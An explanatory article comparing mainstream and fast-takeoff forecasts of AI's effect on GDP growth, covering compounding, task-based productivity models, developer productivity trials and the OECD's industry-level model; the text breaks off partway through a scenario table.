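# AI's effect on GDP: why mainstream estimates and fast-takeoff projections differ

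## What is being forecast and how far apart the forecasts are

Gross domestic product (GDP) is the value of all the final goods and services that an economy produces in a year. Its growth rate is the usual rough measure of how fast a country is getting richer. Since OpenAI released ChatGPT in late 2022, economists, central banks, investment banks and AI companies have tried to forecast how AI will affect GDP growth, and their forecasts are unusually far apart. Most official bodies and academic economists expect AI to add between 0.1 and 1.5 percentage points to yearly growth over the next decade. (Growth that goes from 2 to 3 per cent has risen by one percentage point.) A smaller group, which includes many AI company staff, expects the economy to grow by 10 to 30 per cent a year or more.

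The larger forecasts usually assume a *fast takeoff*, in which AI goes from assisting people to outperforming them at most work within months or a few years. Economists call the result *explosive growth*, meaning growth about ten times faster than in recent history. Davidson (2021), in *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?*, defined it as growth of more than 30 per cent a year in gross world product, the combined GDP of all countries.

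Published forecasts may be for productivity or output, and for the United States or the world, so two figures often cannot be compared directly. Comparing them requires first establishing each forecast's measure, country or region, time period and baseline, and then converting both to the same terms.

### GDP, productivity and the baseline

*Real* GDP leaves out changes in prices, so an economy that sells the same goods for 3 per cent more money has not grown. Statisticians calculate it from goods that change from year to year, which makes it more an index than a count of things. The Stanford economist Phil Trammell told the research group Epoch AI that "real GDP is not a quantity". This matters little at 2 per cent growth but more for the large projections, because an economy with fourteen times today's real GDP would not make fourteen times as many cars and haircuts, and much of its output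 would have no price today to compare with.

The *baseline* is the path GDP would follow without AI. *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, a survey of economists, AI company staff and others, puts typical government and private forecasts of US GDP growth at 2.0 per cent a year in the medium run and 1.7 per cent in the long run. These forecasts can stand in for a baseline, but if one already includes some effect from AI, adding AI's contribution to it counts that part twice.

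Many forecasts are of productivity rather than GDP. *Labour productivity* is output per hour worked, and GDP growth roughly equals growth in hours plus growth in labour productivity. A forecast of labour productivity is therefore also a forecast of GDP only if hours stay on their baseline path, which they may not if AI puts people out of work. *Total factor productivity* (TFP) is output per combined unit of labour and capital, which includes machinery, buildings and software. Suppose a bakery buys a second oven and the same staff bake a fifth more bread an hour. Labour productivity has risen by a fifth, but TFP has risen by less because the extra oven accounts for part of the gain. If the staff had instead baked the extra bread in the old oven through better scheduling, TFP would also have risen by a fifth.

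The same forecast is larger when expressed as labour productivity growth than as total factor productivity (TFP) growth. *Forecasts of AI & Economic Growth* (Cunningham, 2025), a collection of fourteen studies, reports that the OECD expects AI to add 0.25 to 0.6 percentage points a year to US TFP growth, or 0.4 to 0.9 points to labour productivity growth.

A ten-year GDP forecast does not show whether AI's boost to growth is temporary or lasting. Suppose AI raises GDP by 10 per cent over ten years and then adds nothing more. This is a *level effect*. Growth is almost one point a year higher for the decade, then returns to the baseline, and GDP stays 10 per cent higher than it would have been. A *growth effect* of one point a year leads to nearly the same GDP after ten years but continues, and after fifty years the economy is about 63 per cent larger than it would have been. The Penn Wharton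 Budget Model, a research group at the University of Pennsylvania, publishes a longer projection that clearly shows a level effect. In Cunningham's summary, AI raises US GDP by 1.5 per cent by 2035, nearly 3 per cent by 2055 and 3.7 per cent by 2075. The economists Martin Baily, Erik Brynjolfsson and Anton Korinek combine the two effects in their most optimistic projection, with an 18 per cent boost over ten years and a lasting extra point of annual growth.

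### Turning levels into rates

Growth compounds. If GDP starts at Y₀ and grows at a rate g for n years, it ends at Yₙ = Y₀ × (1 + g)ⁿ. To go from a level back to a rate, g = (Yₙ ÷ Y₀)^(1/n) − 1. Here is what various rates do to a US economy of 31 trillion dollars, at constant prices:

| Growth per year | GDP after ten years (trillion dollars) | Years to double |
|---|---|---|
| 2% (baseline) | 37.79 | 35 |
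| 2.07% | 38.05 | 34 |
| 3.5% | 43.7 | 20 |
| 4.7% | 49 | 15 |
| 10% | 80 | 7.3 |
| 18% | 162 | 4.2 |
| 30% | 427 | 2.6 |
| 100% | 31,744 | 1 |

The 2.07 per cent row adds 0.07 percentage points to baseline growth, which is the MIT economist Daron Acemoglu's estimate if TFP gains pass fully into GDP. That adds about 260 billion dollars to GDP in the tenth year. An extra 1.5 points, the top of the mainstream range, adds almost 6 trillion. The two ends of the mainstream range therefore differ by a factor of more than twenty, and they look close together only when compared with 427 trillion.

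People tend to misjudge compounding. Doubling an economy in 15 years sounds like a boom, but it takes growth of only 4.7 per cent a year. Fifteen years at that rate add up to about 70 per cent, and growth on top of earlier growth supplies the other 30 percentage points. (Dividing 70 by the growth rate gives a fair estimate of the doubling time for rates up to about 10 per cent.) For this reason, the economists Moll and Imas (2026), in *Will AI soon lead to double-digit growth?*, suggest first asking how much richer people will be in 15 years, and then working out the rate. An answer of "twice as rich" implies growth of 4.7 per cent a year. Growth of 16.6 per cent a year implies that people will be ten times as rich in 15 years and, if the rate holds, a hundred times as rich in 30.

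The timing of growth matters as much as the rate. An economy that grows at 2 per cent for five more years must then grow at about 6.1 per cent a year for ten years to double within fifteen. The 427 trillion in the table requires 30 per cent growth from the first year, which hardly anyone predicts. If growth rose in equal steps from 2 per cent now to 30 per cent in the tenth year, GDP would end at about 150 trillion. That is still nearly five times today's economy, but applying a 30 per cent forecast for 2035 to the whole decade would almost triple the result.

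### The forecasts side by side

The best-known large figures come from public statements. Moll and Imas report that Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, said in *The New York Times* in February 2026 that AI could push growth to about 10 to 15 per cent a year. In an interview the same month with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, he said 10 to 20 per cent and ruled out 300 per cent. He also worried that growth might reach 50 per cent around Silicon Valley and hardly change elsewhere, in which case a national or world average would describe neither place well.

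Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, suggested in June 2024 that growth could be even faster. In *From AGI to Superintelligence*, a chapter of his *Situational Awareness*, he wrote that it could reach 30 per cent a year and beyond, "quite possibly multiple doublings a year". He acknowledged that regulation, public resistance and a preference for human nannies might hold down the GDP statistics. He supported his view with the economist Robin Hanson's estimates of how long the world economy took to double in each era: 860 years under farming, 58 after the rise of science and commerce, and 15 under industry. Doubling in 15 years means growing 4.7 per cent a year, the rate that Moll and Imas consider massive. The two are compatible because Moll and Imas are writing about advanced economies, while Hanson counts total world output, which includes the effects of population growth and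 of poor countries catching up.

Sholto Douglas, a researcher at Anthropic, advised "pricing in economic doublings into your mental models of the 2030s" in a post that Elon Musk endorsed. Moll and Imas, who quote him, read this as a doubling every year, or annual growth of 100 per cent. But the quoted words don't specify an interval, and three doublings over the decade would need growth of only 23 per cent a year. In October 2026 the Chinese financial site 华尔街见闻 reported, in *Anthropic研究员：2030年代，普通人或比今天的富豪过得更好*, Douglas's view that AI's productive capacity could amount to another world GDP by the early 2030s, which is one doubling. Sri (2025) reported Musk's own prediction in December 2025, in *World's Richest Person Elon Musk Sees Double-Digit US Growth Within 18 Months*, so its deadline is mid-2027. The United States publishes quarterly growth at an annual rate, so a single strong quarter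 might satisfy a loose reading of Musk's claim even if growth over the full year did not.

Other forecasts reach the public only as a level of GDP, without a growth rate. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, told the IMF and World Bank meetings in October 2026 about a company model in which US GDP reaches 44 trillion dollars by 2030, and headlines such as The News International's *AI could boost US GDP to $44 trillion by 2030* (2026) followed. *Anthropic宣布奇点已至！SI或把美国GDP推上44万亿美元* (2026), an article on the Chinese news portal 凤凰网, gives the calculation. Anthropic's baseline is growth of 2 per cent a year, which brings GDP to 33.5 trillion dollars in 2030 at 2025 prices, and its three scenarios end 1.6, 8.3 and 32.4 per cent above that. The 44 trillion figure comes from the highest scenario, which Anthropic labels "extreme". Growth in that scenario averages 7.9 per cent a year over five years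 and reaches 15.4 per cent only around 2030.

The final column of the table below converts each figure to percentage points of annual growth above the baseline (2 per cent for the United States and other advanced economies, 3 per cent for the world). Most rows come from Cunningham, including those for the European Central Bank (ECB), for Korinek and his co-author Donghyun Suh, and for GATE, Epoch AI's model of AI and the world economy. The rows down to Goldman Sachs are mainstream forecasts, and those from Anthropic's extreme scenario onward are fast-takeoff figures.

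| Forecaster and date | What the figure measures | Published figure | Points a year above baseline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Acemoglu, April 2024 | TFP, US, ten years | at most 0.71% in total | 0.07 |
| Penn Wharton, September 2025 | Productivity and GDP, US, to 2035 | 1.5% in total | 0.15 |
| IMF, April 2025 | Productivity, Europe, five years | about 1% in total | 0.2 |
| ECB, March 2025 | TFP, euro area, ten years | 2.9% in total | 0.3 |
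| OECD, December 2024 | TFP, US, ten years | 0.25–0.6 points a year | 0.25–0.6 |
| OECD, June 2025 | Labour productivity, most exposed countries, ten years | 0.4–1.3 points a year | 0.4–1.3 |
| Goldman Sachs, March 2023 | Labour productivity, US, ten years after wide adoption | just under 1.5 points a year | 1.5 |
| Anthropic, "substantial", September 2026 | GDP, US, to 2030 | 8.3% in total | 1.6 |
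| Anthropic, "extreme", September 2026 | GDP, US, to 2030 | 32.4% in total | 5.9 |
| Amodei, February 2026 | GDP, no end date | 10–15% a year | 8–13 |
| Korinek and Suh, March 2024 | Output, advanced economy, full automation within 20 years | about 18% a year | 16 |
| Epoch AI (GATE), March 2025 | Gross world product, by 2035 | 30% a year | 27 |
| Aschenbrenner, June 2024 | GDP, after superintelligence | 30% a year "and beyond" | 28 or more |

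The rows do not all cover the same years, even in common units. Goldman Sachs's ten-year period starts when businesses have widely adopted AI, so its 1.5 points may apply mostly to the 2030s.

O'Neill, Vrizzi and colleagues (2026), in *The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence*, attribute the spread largely to profession, because AI researchers anticipate artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system able to do almost any intellectual task a person can, and economists mostly do not. This works as a rule of thumb, but there are prominent exceptions. Korinek and Suh are economists, and they produced one of the highest modelled figures. On the AI side, Ege Erdil, the lead author of GATE, has said he does not personally expect US growth to average 30 per cent over the next ten years. In 2025, Clark also predicted growth of only 3 to 5 per cent, in the Conversations with Tyler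 episode *Jack Clark on AI's Uneven Impact*.

Other forecasts fall in between. The policy institute RAND simulated the years 2025 to 2045 and found that AI agents could make the economy grow 3.8 percentage points faster. Moll and Imas think growth above 10 per cent is extremely unlikely in the next 10 to 15 years, and consider 4 to 5 per cent much more reasonable. Fortune's *Anthropic's new research maps three wildly different futures for the AI economy* (2026) correctly presented them as doubters of Anthropic's bolder scenarios. But the "substantial" scenario amounts to total growth of about 3.6 per cent a year, which is below their 4 to 5 per cent.

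### Comparisons that go wrong

The most common error is to compare a ten-year total with a yearly rate. AI Frontiers' *The Quadrillion-Dollar Disagreement on AI and the Economy* (2026), otherwise a useful guide to the debate, compares Acemoglu's 0.71 per cent over ten years with Korinek's 18 per cent a year, and divides 18 by 0.71 to get a 25-fold difference. In percentage points added to annual growth, Acemoglu's figure is 0.07 and Korinek's is 16, a factor of more than 200. Over ten years, Acemoglu's gain totals 0.71 per cent, while Korinek's rate would leave the economy some 330 per cent above its baseline. Even these corrected ratios are rough, because Acemoglu's figure is for TFP and Korinek's is for output.

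The wording usually shows whether a figure is cumulative or a rate. "Over ten years", "by 2035" and "in total" go with cumulative figures, while "annual" and "a year" go with rates. Rates are also sometimes mistaken for cumulative figures. 凤凰网 describes the 15.4 per cent in Anthropic's extreme scenario as extra GDP, but that is the growth rate around 2030, and the extra GDP is 32.4 per cent. The article's own numbers reveal the mistake, since adding 15.4 per cent to 33.5 trillion gives less than 39 trillion, well short of the article's 44 trillion.

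It is just as easy to confuse total growth with growth above the baseline. Cunningham's column for "annual excess growth" lists plus 18 per cent for Korinek and Suh and plus 30 per cent for Epoch AI, but both are total rates. A reader can tell which kind a figure is by asking what it would be if AI had no effect. Excess growth would be zero, and total growth would be about 2 or 3 per cent. Adding a 2 per cent baseline to Epoch AI's 30 per cent counts the baseline twice. Over ten years, that mistake would raise the projected size of the US economy from 427 trillion dollars to 498 trillion, a difference of more than twice its present size.

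Forecasts of productivity growth and GDP growth can also differ within the same study. Economists at the Bank for International Settlements, which serves central banks, assumed in 2024 that AI would add 1.5 percentage points a year to productivity growth for a decade. In their model, GDP ends up almost 30 per cent higher than without AI. If GDP had risen only as much as productivity, the increase would have been about 16 per cent. Cunningham lists the study at 2.5 per cent a year, so figures of 1.5 and 2.5 may both come from the same paper.

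The title of the AI Frontiers article refers to a quadrillion dollars, which the article describes as the gap between the forecasts by 2035. This figure appears to be the difference in total output over ten years, not in 2035 alone. A US economy that starts at $31 trillion in 2026 and grows at 30 per cent a year would produce about $330 trillion in 2035. From 2026 to 2035, it would produce about $980 trillion more in total than the baseline.

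## Estimating the gain from the tasks AI can do

Most mainstream forecasts start from a *task-based model*, which treats production as a long list of tasks that people or machines can do. Forecasters estimate how much of this work AI could do more cheaply and how large the saving would be, then multiply the two. *The simple macroeconomics of AI* (Acemoglu, 2024) established this method of forecasting. Of the forecasts Cunningham collected, the IMF's and the ECB's use the same framework, and Penn Wharton's uses one of its inputs.

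The calculation takes only a minute to rerun, but the estimated gain ranges from less than 0.1 to more than 1.2 percentage points a year, depending on which studies supply the inputs.

### Hulten's theorem

The multiplication rests on a result that the economist Charles Hulten proved in 1978. When one activity becomes slightly cheaper, *Hulten's theorem* gives the rise in the whole economy's TFP as the saving times that activity's share of the economy. If bookkeeping makes up 5 per cent of GDP and software makes it 10 per cent cheaper, TFP rises by 0.05 × 0.10, or 0.5 per cent. For many activities at once, the forecaster adds up the products:

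growth in TFP = s₁ × a₁ + s₂ × a₂ + …

Here s is each activity's share and a is its productivity gain.

Most of this is accounting. The country can do the same bookkeeping as before with resources worth 0.5 per cent of GDP left over, and use them to make something else. Firms will also respond to the lower price, perhaps by keeping more detailed accounts, but this adds very little. They were already buying bookkeeping up to the point where a bit more was worth just what it cost, so the extra bookkeeping is worth only slightly more than its new price. (The argument assumes competitive markets. Where monopolies or taxes hold prices well above costs, moving resources between activities can bring sizeable gains or losses of its own.)

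When the saving is large, the response matters much more. Its size depends on the *elasticity of substitution*, which measures how easily one input or task can replace another. The table compares the theorem's estimates with exact calculations for the bookkeeping example.

| Calculation | TFP gain if bookkeeping gets 10% cheaper | TFP gain if it gets 90% cheaper |
|---|---|---|
| Hulten's theorem | 0.50% | 4.5% |
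| Exact, elasticity 0 (output needs a fixed amount of bookkeeping) | 0.50% | 4.7% |
| Exact, elasticity 1 (bookkeeping keeps its share of spending) | 0.53% | 12% |
| Exact, elasticity 2 (bookkeeping readily replaces other work) | 0.56% | 45% |

The theorem's estimate is close for a 10 per cent saving, whatever the elasticity, but can be too low by a factor of ten for a 90 per cent saving. Acemoglu uses an average saving of 14.4 per cent of a task's cost, so the theorem works well for his inputs, but it would work very badly for a forecast in which AI does most work almost for free.

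### One formula, two forecasts

In practice, forecasters split the share and the saving into two parts each:

TFP gain = exposed share of GDP × share of that work where AI is profitable × saving on labour × labour's share of cost

*Exposure* is the share of work, by value, that AI could do or speed up. The last input, labour's share of a task's cost, is needed because studies of AI at work measure savings in labour, while most tasks also use equipment and office space. If labour is 53.5 per cent of a task's cost, a 27 per cent saving on labour cuts the total cost by 14.4 per cent.

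In Acemoglu's estimate, $20 of every $100 that the US economy produces comes from tasks exposed to AI. AI is profitable for 23 per cent of that, or $4.60. Labour accounts for 53.5 per cent of the $4.60, or $2.46, and AI saves 27 per cent of that labour cost, or 66 cents. This gives a TFP gain of 0.66 per cent over ten years, or just under 0.07 percentage points a year.

Aghion and Bunel (2024), in *AI and Growth*, use the same formula with inputs based on their own reading of the evidence. They get 0.60 × 0.50 × 0.40 × 0.57, or 6.8 per cent over ten years, which is 0.68 percentage points a year. MIT Stone Center's online calculator, *Forecasting the Impacts of AI on Productivity*, lists the two sets of inputs side by side. The table also shows how much of the tenfold gap each input accounts for, and what Acemoglu's total would be if he changed only that input.

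| Input | Acemoglu | Aghion and Bunel | Ratio | Share of the gap | Acemoglu's total with this input changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exposed share of GDP | 20% | 60% | 3.0 | 47% | 1.99% |
| Share where AI is profitable | 23% | 50% | 2.2 | 33% | 1.44% |
| Saving on labour | 27% | 40% | 1.5 | 17% | 0.98% |
| Labour's share of cost | 53.5% | 57% | 1.07 | 3% | 0.71% |
| TFP gain over ten years | 0.66% | 6.8% | 10.3 | 100% | |

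(Because the inputs multiply, the shares of the gap use logarithms. The logarithm of 3.0 is 47 per cent of the logarithm of 10.3.)

The bottom-right figure, 0.71 per cent, also appears in Acemoglu's working paper of April 2024, which many summaries still quote. The version published in *Economic Policy* gives 0.66 per cent. The whole difference comes from a revision to the labour share. Aghion and Bunel used the working paper's 57 per cent, whereas the published article's numbers imply 53.5 per cent.

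Aghion and Bunel also give a range for each of the other inputs: 18.5 to 68 per cent for exposure, 23 to 80 per cent for profitability, and 27 to 40 per cent for the saving. Multiplying all the low values gives 0.07 points a year, and multiplying all the high ones gives 1.24. What they call their median estimate, 0.68, is the product of the values they find most plausible and has no other statistical meaning.

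Omitting an input can change an estimate as much as choosing a different value for it. The 18 per cent boost in Baily, Brynjolfsson and Korinek's projection is the product of two figures that Cunningham quotes: AI makes cognitive workers 30 per cent more productive, and cognitive work is about 60 per cent of the economy. They make no deduction for work where using AI would be unprofitable, or for the part of a task's cost that is not labour. Using Aghion and Bunel's values for those two inputs would reduce the boost to about 5 per cent.

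### Exposure

*GPTs are GPTs* (Eloundou, Manning and colleagues, 2023) produced the best-known exposure ratings. It used O\*NET, a US government database that breaks 1,016 occupations into 19,265 tasks. A task counted as exposed if a large language model (LLM), the kind of system behind ChatGPT, could at least halve the time needed to do it without lowering quality. Both people and GPT-4 rated the tasks. The human raters were the authors, three of whom worked at OpenAI, and annotators who had reviewed model outputs for the company.

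About 15 per cent of tasks were exposed with a chatbot alone. The share rose to 47 per cent in the human ratings and 56 per cent in GPT-4's when it included tasks for which someone could build suitable software on top of the model. The study's preferred measure gives these software-dependent tasks half weight, so the shares become 31 and 35 per cent. A forecaster could therefore take any figure from 15 to 56 per cent from this one study. In Acemoglu's formula, that range would give a ten-year gain of about 0.5 to 1.9 per cent.

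The ratings of individual tasks are not very reliable. People and GPT-4 agreed on 81 per cent of labels for whether a chatbot alone would be enough, but two raters who each picked about 15 per cent of tasks at random would agree on about 75 per cent. The correlation between the human and GPT-4 labels was only 0.22, compared with 0.65 for the broad measure that includes future software. Eloundou and colleagues acknowledge that their raters did not know many of the jobs first-hand, and that barbers were rated as fairly exposed.

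Acemoglu's 20 per cent comes from another index in the same data. GPT-4 helped to score this index, which estimates how much of each task AI could perform. He weighted occupations by their total pay, so the result is a share of the wage bill. Aghion and Bunel took their 60 per cent from a study by Carlo Pizzinelli and others that started from the abilities a job requires. Aghion and Bunel acknowledge that the study does not give a share of GDP, but they assume that the share would be similar.

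The two figures differ mostly because they use different definitions. A strict definition covers only work that AI can transform, while a loose one also includes work where it helps a little. Using a looser definition should therefore lower the average saving, but Aghion and Bunel raise both the share of tasks and the average saving.

A better argument for a figure above 20 per cent is that the ratings are old. Eloundou and colleagues asked their raters to consider chatbots from the GPT-3.5 generation and did not try to predict when better ones would arrive. As models improve, more tasks count as exposed under the same definition. Acemoglu's 20 per cent is best read as an estimate of what people in 2023 thought AI could do, which is a cautious starting point for a forecast to 2034.

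### Where AI is profitable

Even if AI can do a task, paying a person may be cheaper. *Beyond AI Exposure* (Svanberg, Li and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a bakery whose five bakers earn $48,000 each and spend about 6 per cent of their time checking ingredients. A camera system that spots spoiled food would save the bakery about $14,000 a year in wages, but in the paper's main estimate, a custom system costs $1.77 million to build and $243,000 a year to maintain.

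They made this comparison for 414 visual tasks in US businesses, such as inspecting products and reading scans. They asked people who knew the jobs how accurately each task had to be done, then estimated the cost of building an equally accurate system and running it for five years. These tasks account for 1.6 per cent of pay in US businesses, and replacing the worker would save money on tasks that account for 0.4 per cent. That is 23 per cent of the pay for the visual tasks, and Acemoglu applied this share to all the tasks AI can do.

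The estimate holds up fairly well within computer vision. Changing any one cost assumption raised it to 33 per cent at most, and doubling the value of the AI's work raised it to 30 per cent. Costs must fall by large multiples to raise the estimate even modestly, because so much of the work is scattered across small firms and small parts of jobs.

Whether the figure carries over to language models is much less certain. Brookings' *The last mile problem in AI* argues that the two technologies are similar enough, since both need costly adaptation to each business. This is plausible for a system that handles insurance claims from start to finish, but less so for a lawyer who wants help with a first draft, because a general chatbot can do that without custom engineering. Svanberg and colleagues' low-cost test may be a better guide. With free data, free computing and only a small engineering team,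 AI was worthwhile for 49 per cent of exposed pay.

Aghion and Bunel also arrive at about 50 per cent, but by a different method. Svanberg and colleagues project how the profitable share would grow if AI systems got cheaper each year, and Aghion and Bunel use the projection for ten years of 22 per cent annual cost declines, the rate at which computing prices have recently fallen. But computing is a small part of the cost of these systems. On Svanberg and colleagues' assumptions, the computing time needed to do the work of one full-time worker costs about $800 a year, against $1.77 million for the engineers who build the system. For total costs to fall by 22 per cent a year, engineering and data would have to get cheaper at that pace too. AI coding tools could help with this.

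Sharing a system among many firms could change the result more than cheaper chips would. *Economics of Human and AI Collaboration* (Li, Aboutorabi and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up by several of the same researchers, models firms that choose how accurate an AI system to buy and leave the remaining work to people. Accuracy gets disproportionately expensive near perfection, so the cheapest choice is often a system that does part of the task. In the model, automating about 11 per cent of exposed pay makes economic sense for firms acting alone. The proportion rises sharply when all firms that need a task done can share one system.

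This work also exposes a mismatch in Acemoglu's formula. His 23 per cent comes from a study of AI that replaces a person in a task, while his 27 per cent saving comes from studies of AI that assists one. If AI replaces the person, the labour saving is 100 per cent, and the product becomes 2.5 per cent before subtracting the cost of the AI. If AI only assists, it needs far less custom engineering and might be profitable for nearly all exposed work, so the product approaches 2.9 per cent. Both are upper limits, and the true figures would be lower, perhaps much lower. But Acemoglu's total is smaller than it needs to be in either case, because it combines the low profitability of replacement with the low savings of assistance.

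### How much labour AI saves

The saving of 27 per cent is the average of two results. Erik Brynjolfsson and others found a 14 per cent rise in output among customer-service staff whose company gave them an AI assistant, and Shakked Noy and Whitney Zhang found a 40 per cent gain on professional writing tasks in an experiment. Acemoglu excluded a third study, by Sida Peng and others, in which programmers gained 56 per cent, because it tested a single narrow task. Aghion and Bunel include it, and for customer service they use the gain of about 25 per cent that staff reached within three months. Their figure of 40 per cent is the average of 25, 40 and 56.

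When gains are large, it matters whether a study reports extra output or saved time. A tool that doubles output per hour halves the labour cost of each unit, so the saving to enter in the formula is 50 per cent, not 100.

All these experiments used tasks at which AI was likely to do well, so Acemoglu reduces his estimate. He calls a task *easy to learn* if success is clear and measurable, and *hard to learn* if it depends heavily on context and has no objective measure of success. AI has to learn hard tasks mostly by imitating people, so he expects smaller gains from them. He estimates that at most 73 per cent of exposed work is easy, and assumes that the rest gains a quarter as much. This lowers the total from 0.66 to 0.53 per cent. He describes these assumptions as speculative, but they have little effect on the total, which would still be 0.48 per cent if hard tasks gained nothing.

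The saving can vary widely within one occupation, such as software development. In early 2025, METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, ran a trial with 16 experienced developers working on their own open-source projects. It randomly allowed or barred AI on each of their 246 tasks. The programmer Simon Willison reported that the developers took 19 per cent longer with AI, yet believed afterwards that it had made them 20 per cent faster. Much of the work depended on their close knowledge of their projects, so it was closer to Acemoglu's hard tasks than Peng's short exercise was.

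METR began a larger trial with newer tools in August 2025. According to *AI coding tools and productivity*, the ten developers who returned from the first trial were now 18 per cent faster with AI. The 47 newcomers were 4 per cent faster, which is statistically indistinguishable from no change. *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (TFD, 2026), a separate analysis of the data, estimated a speedup of 6 per cent overall and 12 per cent on tasks where the developers had expected AI to help substantially.

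These figures are probably too low. METR (2026) considers them unreliable, mainly because many developers refused to join a study in which they would sometimes have to work without AI. Others joined but held back some of their tasks, as METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) explains. If the people and tasks that benefit most from AI are missing, the average understates the gain. METR concludes that recent models speed developers up materially, but it cannot say by how much.

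With a saving of 6 per cent instead of 27, Acemoglu's total would be 0.15 per cent. That is a weak forecast for the whole economy, since the 6 per cent comes from one occupation and a flawed sample. But the first trial undermines the formula's assumption that firms use AI only where it is profitable. If workers can be 19 per cent slower with AI and feel 20 per cent faster, some firms will adopt it where it loses them money. The trial also casts doubt on surveys that ask people how much time AI saves them.

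Evidence from actual use is more favourable. Anthropic has applied the same task-based framework to data on how people use its model Claude, and *AI Economics* (2026) reports the result as 0.7 to 1.8 points of extra productivity growth a year. The lower end matches Aghion and Bunel's estimate. However, people tend to bring Claude the tasks it does well, so the savings in those conversations are probably higher than the average for all exposed work. The controlled trials understate the savings, because the keenest users did not take part. A saving of 27 per cent lies between the two, and the 2025 and 2026 evidence gives no strong reason to change it, though it does give reason to distrust any forecast that depends on the exact figure.

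### What the formula leaves out

The formula gives the value of doing today's tasks more cheaply. Acemoglu says that AI could also raise productivity in other ways, and that he leaves most of them out of his main estimate.

Machines may continue to improve at a task after taking it over. The economists Jones and Tonetti point out that when automation advances gradually, firms switch from a worker to a machine just when the two cost the same, so the switch itself adds nothing to productivity. The gain comes afterwards, because machines improve faster than people, by at least 3 percentage points a year in the industries Jones and Tonetti examined. If machines took over all the work for which Acemoglu thinks AI will be profitable (4.6 per cent of the economy) and improved that much faster, they would add about 0.14 points a year to TFP growth. That is twice his whole estimate, and it would continue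 beyond the ten years his estimate covers.

The gain from reorganising work is harder to estimate. Aghion and Bunel recount that when factories first installed electric power, they kept the layout of the water-powered mill, with rows of machines along one central shaft. The large gains came in the 1910s, when each machine got its own motor and owners could arrange the floor to suit the work, which led to the assembly line. A task-by-task estimate made in 1900 would have included the saving from turning the shaft more cheaply, but not the gain from the assembly line. Svanberg and colleagues likewise assume that adopting AI does not change the list of tasks.

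The estimate also leaves out new products, which could raise GDP without making people better off. Acemoglu's example is social media. He draws on research suggesting that it brings in about $53 a month per user while making people worse off by the equivalent of $19. He speculates that manipulative uses of AI and arms races in computer security could together have a similar effect, raising measured GDP by 2 per cent and lowering welfare by 0.72 per cent.

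The largest omission from these estimates is AI's effect on research. AI that helps scientists find new ideas could raise the growth rate itself, whereas cheaper tasks raise only the level of output. Acemoglu thinks large advances of this kind are unlikely within ten years. Aghion and Bunel leave them out because they are too hard to quantify, and say that their estimate may therefore be a lower bound, although weak competition among AI companies could make the gain smaller.

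These omissions matter because no choice of inputs to the formula can close the gap between mainstream and fast-takeoff forecasts. Suppose that AI could profitably do every task in the economy and eliminated labour costs completely. With labour at 57 per cent of costs, the formula would give a TFP gain of 57 per cent over ten years, or 4.6 per cent a year. Hulten's theorem is unreliable for a change this large, but a direct calculation also gives less than 10 per cent a year. If costs fell by 57 per cent, the same spending would buy 2.3 times as much, which over ten years is growth of 8.8 per cent a year. To get sustained growth of 10 to 30 per cent a year, a forecaster has to add something that the formula lacks, such as machines that build more machines or research that speeds itself up.

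## How central banks and official bodies build their estimates

Official bodies mostly keep the task-based formula and add detail to it, because finance ministries and central banks want to know which industries will gain, how soon, and whether the gains will last after prices and jobs change in response. This detail makes the estimates more useful for policy, but it usually changes the totals less than the choice of inputs does.

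### The OECD model

Three economists at the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, built the most detailed official model in *Miracle or Myth?* (Filippucci, Gal and Schief, 2024). They estimate a gain for each industry and then combine the gains.

An industry's gain over ten years is the product of three inputs: the gain on a task when someone uses AI for it, the share of the industry's tasks exposed to AI, and the *diffusion share*, which is the share of exposed work on which AI is used. The OECD economists approximate the diffusion share by the share of firms that use AI. In a presentation of the paper, Filippucci, Gal and Schief (2025) give a task gain of 30 per cent in every industry and a diffusion share of either 23 or 40 per cent. Exposure varies most. In finance, information technology and professional services, 50 per cent of tasks are exposed to the language models of 2023,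 and 80 per cent if firms add software built on them. In farming, mining and construction, the corresponding shares are about 10 and 30 per cent.

A bank therefore becomes 3.5 per cent more productive over ten years with the low inputs (0.30 × 0.50 × 0.23) and 9.6 per cent with the high ones (0.30 × 0.80 × 0.40). A building firm gains 0.7 per cent with the low inputs and 3.6 per cent with the high ones.

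For the whole US economy, the low inputs give a TFP gain of about 2.5 per cent over ten years, nearly four times Acemoglu's 0.66 per cent. Both calculations use a figure of 23 per cent, but Acemoglu's is the share of exposed work where AI is profitable. More than half of the gap arises because Acemoglu applies the saving only to the labour part of a task's cost, which cuts the saving from 27 per cent to 14.4, while the OECD economists apply their whole 30 per cent. In *Macroeconomic productivity gains from Artificial Intelligence in G7 economies*, Filippucci, Gal and colleagues (2025) explain that finishing a task sooner also saves computer and office time. This is reasonable for a clerk, but less so for a technician whose machine runs at the same speed however quickly the paperwork gets done.

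The next step is to add the links between industries. When banks become more productive, they can charge builders less, so builders' costs fall even if AI does not help with the building work itself. An industry's weight is therefore its total sales, including sales to other firms, as a share of GDP, and these weights add up to more than 100 per cent.

The last step subtracts the loss from *Baumol's growth disease*, named after William Baumol, who described it in 1967. When an industry improves quickly, its prices and its share of spending tend to fall, so slower industries count for more in average productivity growth. Between 1995 and 2007, TFP in US computer and electronics manufacturing rose by around 800 per cent, while the industry's share of the economy fell from 2.2 to 1.7 per cent.

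The size of the loss depends on whether people can change jobs. A hypothetical economy has 50 lawyers and 50 builders, and every house needs one contract. AI makes the lawyers 20 per cent more productive but does not help the builders. The simple formula gives a gain of 10 per cent. If lawyers can retrain, four or five of them become builders, and the economy produces 9.1 per cent more houses with contracts. If nobody can change jobs, the lawyers can draft more contracts but the builders cannot build more houses, so useful output does not rise.

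Filippucci, Gal and Schief prove in their *Supplemental Appendix to "Aggregate Productivity Gains from AI"* that, in a simple economy with many industries, moving people into the industry with slower growth helps. If they stay in the fast-growing industry, it produces more, but its price has to fall so far to find buyers that the industry's share of spending shrinks even more.

Five scenarios combine these steps:

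| Scenario | Gain on exposed tasks | Exposure | Firms using AI | Can spending, labour and capital shift easily? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Low adoption | 30% | Language models of 2023 | 23% | Yes |
| 2. High adoption | 30% | With added software | 40% | Yes |
| 3. High but uneven adoption | 30% | With added software | 40% on average | No |
| 4. Very large gains in a few industries | 100% in the three most exposed industries, 14% elsewhere | Language models of 2023 | 40% | No |
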